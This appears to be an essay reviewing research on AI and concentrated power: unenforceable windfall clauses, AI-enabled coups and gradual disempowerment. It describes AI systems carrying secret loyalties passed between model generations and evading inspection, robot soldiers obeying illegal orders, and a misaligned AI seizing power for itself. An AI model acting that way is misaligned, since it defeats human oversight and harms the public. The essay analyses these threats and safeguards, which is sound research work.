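Two-thirds of people prefer health care to cash, two-thirds prefer cash to research, and two-thirds prefer research to health care. Whatever the ruler chooses, two-thirds would rather have something else. Korinek and Balwit cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that the only general method of combining preferences that avoids such problems is to let one person dictate every choice.

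They suggest that AI should follow the preferences that nearly everyone shares, which societies often express as rights, and that political institutions should settle the rest. They think nearly everyone may agree that nobody should build AI that replaces all human labour without making sure people have enough to live on. A generous ruler could meet that condition without sharing control, but the disputed questions require shared control.

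### When the winner stops paying

Take a company that has signed a windfall clause, earns $2.4 trillion in a year and owes $251 billion. If it refuses to pay, the fund that distributes the money sues. A court orders payment, banks freeze the company's accounts, and the police can enter its buildings if it still resists. Suppose that losing this fight would cost the company a full year's profit. Leaving aside conscience and reputation, it will pay as long as

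chance of enforcement × $2.4 trillion > $251 billion,

or whenever the chance of enforcement is above about 10.5%. If the company earned a tenth of gross world product, it would owe 18.1% of its profit, so the chance would have to be above 18.1%. A bigger windfall therefore calls for a more reliable enforcer, just as the company is becoming harder to coerce.

The company might develop superintelligence well before anyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says that the first project with such a lead might quickly automate more than 99% of the economy, raise its own army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up, a scenario it calls speculative but plausible. A judge could still rule against such a company, but nobody could enforce the ruling. The company would decide for itself whether to keep paying and whether to hand power back.

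A state could default even more easily. Suppose a government takes over the company, promises a tenth of the income to other countries and then gains a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries could no longer deter a default by threatening sanctions or, as a last resort, force. The government's own voters might still be able to remove it, but they have little financial reason to do so, because they keep the money that foreigners lose.

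A promise to share the income can hold even when nobody can enforce it. The winners may be sincere, and in a rich enough world keeping the promise costs them almost nothing. But without enforcement, everyone else loses their claim to the money. The payment becomes a gift, and the giver can attach conditions to it, such as political obedience. An enforcer does not guarantee that a promise will last, either. OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns while two state attorneys general were supervising the change.

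Technology might eventually make promises harder to break. In their paper for Forethought, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that two countries could verifiably program their automated armies to obey a treaty, or set up independent "treaty bots" to enforce it. A company could perhaps bind its AI to a windfall clause in the same way. Other parties would have to check the programming before the company gained its advantage, and nobody could be allowed to retrain the AI afterwards. Such a commitment might last forever, even if everyone came to regret it.

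*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, an online summary of a paper on such agreements, favours making at least some of them early, while nobody knows who will win. It includes ways to void clearly misconceived deals, which would reduce the danger of locking in a mistake. But somebody must decide which deals qualify, and a winner would have a strong incentive to control that decision.

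### How a few people could seize control

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. Dafoe had worried that autonomous weapons would replace soldiers who might refuse an order, and the paper extends this worry to officials and other workers.

A leader could replace these people with machines loyal only to the leader. In one scenario, a country threatened by a rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. It trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order.

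The head of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty. Once AI does most of the company's research, the head could order it to build that loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors. An army might eventually buy robots that pass its security tests and later join a coup. Researchers have already built simple models with hidden aims. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, teams that could study a model's training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not, so an inspector who sees only the finished product might also miss a secret loyalty.

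A few people might also keep the most capable AI for themselves. Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to have enough chips by 2030 for about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as a brain, the company could run between

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion

copies, each able to do the work of a top expert. For comparison, about 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide. Whoever directed this workforce could design new weapons, hack into an army's robots or plan a more conventional takeover. They might not need to defeat the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

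All of this requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power. Plotters who succeeded might also fail to keep that power. In the online discussion *AI-enabled coups*, a reader argues that they would have to trust their AI and could not easily use other people to control it, so a misaligned AI could very easily take power for itself.

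MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about loyal automated armies and military takeovers, but two of their mechanisms need not break any law. One is the shift of income from workers to owners that Bostrom had described in 2014. The other is that a leading company or country could make a temporary lead permanent by buying up rare minerals, filing patents on a huge scale or building solar farms on the high seas before anyone else does.

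An early lead matters more when growth accelerates. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. Suppose instead that both follow the path e^(t²), where t is time, and that one is ahead by a single unit of time. The ratio between them is then

e^((t+1)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(2t+1),

which is about 20 when t = 1 and about 150 when t = 2. The follower does everything the leader did, only later, and still ends up with less than 1% of their combined economy.

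### Losing control without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if nobody tried to take it from them. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human labour and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

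A government that relies on workers' taxes has good reason to educate those workers and keep them reasonably content. Governments that rely on oil income depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would be in a similar position.

Competition drives this without anyone having to plan it, as in Dafoe's account of value erosion. The pressure is hard to resist in one area because it also comes from other areas. For example, voters might want the state to protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

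In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay well off through investments, redistribution or a universal basic income but gradually lose their influence. Household spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. If it tripled while the economy grew fiftyfold, its share would fall to

70% × 3 ÷ 50 ≈ 4%.

Even if every benefit-sharing payment arrived on time and every family became three times richer, most businesses could still have little reason to care what families wanted. This is a serious problem, and the payments could hide it, since people whose incomes are rising may not notice that they are losing influence. If AI later competed with people for land and energy, those without influence might be unable to protect even their incomes.

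The comparison with oil states does not prove that this outcome is inevitable. Norwegians still elect the government that controls their oil fund, although Norway was already a democracy when it found oil. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. Strikes, unrest or a collapse in consumer demand might slow that progress and give people time to respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power does not by itself prove that disempowerment will be permanent. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must also explain why elections, courts and other ways of correcting mistakes would fail.

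Kulveit and colleagues do give such an explanation, since they expect AI to weaken several of these safeguards together. The speed at which this would happen is much less certain. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. Even rulers might not benefit. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that a government can gain control at its people's expense, but that several parties can also lose control at the same time.

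### What the early texts had already seen

Most of these dangers appear in some form in the texts of 2014–2020:

| Danger | In the early texts | Added later |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers no longer need the public | Dafoe's robust totalitarianism; automated security in the policy desiderata | Secret loyalties that let a company's executives stage a coup |
| The first developer dominates | Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage | A detailed account of how a leader could lock in its position by legal means |
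| Competition wears away what people value | Dafoe's value erosion | The idea that the economy, culture and the state weaken one another's safeguards, perhaps while people grow richer |
| A rich company escapes its promises | The Windfall Clause's warning about bribed or threatened judges | Treaties that machines enforce |

Early authors usually treated concentrated power as one of several dangers, and sometimes as a way to prevent the others. Later authors made it a subject in its own right and described the technical steps that could lead to it. They also paid more attention to executives. Davidson and colleagues ask how to stop the chief executive of an AI company from taking over the country, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues had mainly asked how such a company could be persuaded to give money away.

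### The case for keeping control in fewer hands

Spreading control can make other dangers worse. In the 2013 racing model, adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. With more owners, there are also more chances that one will misuse a dangerous system or let someone steal it, and more parties must agree before everyone can stop. Davidson and colleagues accept that a single project could reduce racing, spend more on safety and better protect its models from foreign spies.

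They still advise against a single project unless other risks make it necessary. Outsiders would know much less than the project about how to create and detect secret loyalties, so they could not audit it reliably. With no competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best AI to anyone else. The government and the army would also depend on a single supplier, so any flaw or hidden loyalty in its systems would affect both.

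Much depends on whether spreading control means giving more people their own AI or giving them a say over the same one. Suppose there are five possible holders, and that each independently has a 10% chance of making the wrong choice when it matters:

| Arrangement | Someone abuses the AI | A necessary pause fails | A necessary action is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 10% | 10% |
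| Five holders, each with their own AI | 41% | 41% | 0.001% |
| One AI, which runs if three of the five agree | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| One AI, which runs only if all five agree | 0.001% | 0.001% | 41% |

Abuse is most likely with five separate systems, and a pause fails if even one holder ignores it. But the other four holders can resist an abuser, whereas nobody can resist a sole holder. Majority control does best in this example, but only because the holders choose independently. If three of them answered to the same president, they would amount to one holder. Whoever maintains the vote-counting mechanism might also be able to disable it.

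### Proposals for dividing control

Davidson and colleagues apply the same idea to armies. Each officer would command only a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general would need human subordinates to direct many of them. Alternatively, a large group would obey only orders that several people had approved, perhaps with a court able to veto them. Armies would also buy AI from several developers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's AI could not spread to all of an army's systems. This safeguard is weaker if the suppliers all build on the same underlying model. The market is already concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 88% of the business market for access to language models in 2025.

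The proposed safeguards within AI companies include having different teams control different stages of training, letting outside auditors see the training data, and having models refuse to help with a coup. AI that is good at strategy would be shared widely, including with opposition parties. AI that can break into computers would go first to the people who defend important systems, and several government bodies would oversee military AI.

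These rules would slow companies down, and it is unclear what an AI should do when two authorities disagree about the law. A determined leader could also abolish many of the rules. Davidson and colleagues reply that a company's government customers could not change its terms of service on their own. They add that many leaders might consider a coup only if they had an easy opportunity, so even removable safeguards could prevent some attempts. Their reply is more convincing for democracies with independent courts and legislatures than for states where one person already controls both.

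Other proposals would divide power between countries. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a plan that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and several companies in several countries would advance gradually. Companies would reveal everything except their model weights so that outsiders could check their work. The plan tries to avoid both a race and a monopoly, but it needs unusually close cooperation. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the political obstacles, including a gridlocked Congress and tension with China.

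*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives more weight to central restraint, because advanced AI could disrupt economies, provoke wars and help malicious actors. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an Executive Council that could amend the treaty and verify compliance. Its only members at first, and perhaps permanently, would be the United States and China. Two rivals can check each other, which is safer than one unchecked power, but they could also change the rules for every other country that joined.

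*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes checks and balances within countries. Independent bodies could force AI companies to hand over evidence, and any authority people gave an AI would expire unless they renewed it. Publicly owned AI would keep citizens and governments from depending entirely on private companies. The expiry dates address the gradual loss of control more directly than a payment could, because they make people decide again whether to delegate. But they would achieve little if by then nobody knew how to do the work without AI. The paper also warns that too much distribution can start a race to the bottom, while too much centralisation leaves a single point of failure.

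Bostrom's open global investment plan would give shareholders around the world income and a little control. *Open Global Investment*, an online comparison of governance models, reports his argument that the plan is robust because it uses property rights already tested in practice. But property rights also depend on enforcement, and a company or host government with a decisive advantage could ignore foreign shareholders as easily as it could ignore a windfall clause.

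Foreign countries would be in a stronger position if they held something the leader needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. A government that broke its promises could then lose access to the machines its power depended on. This leverage would last only until the leader could build its own chip factories, which superintelligence might help it do quickly. Only the countries with the factories would have this leverage, and most of the world's people live elsewhere.
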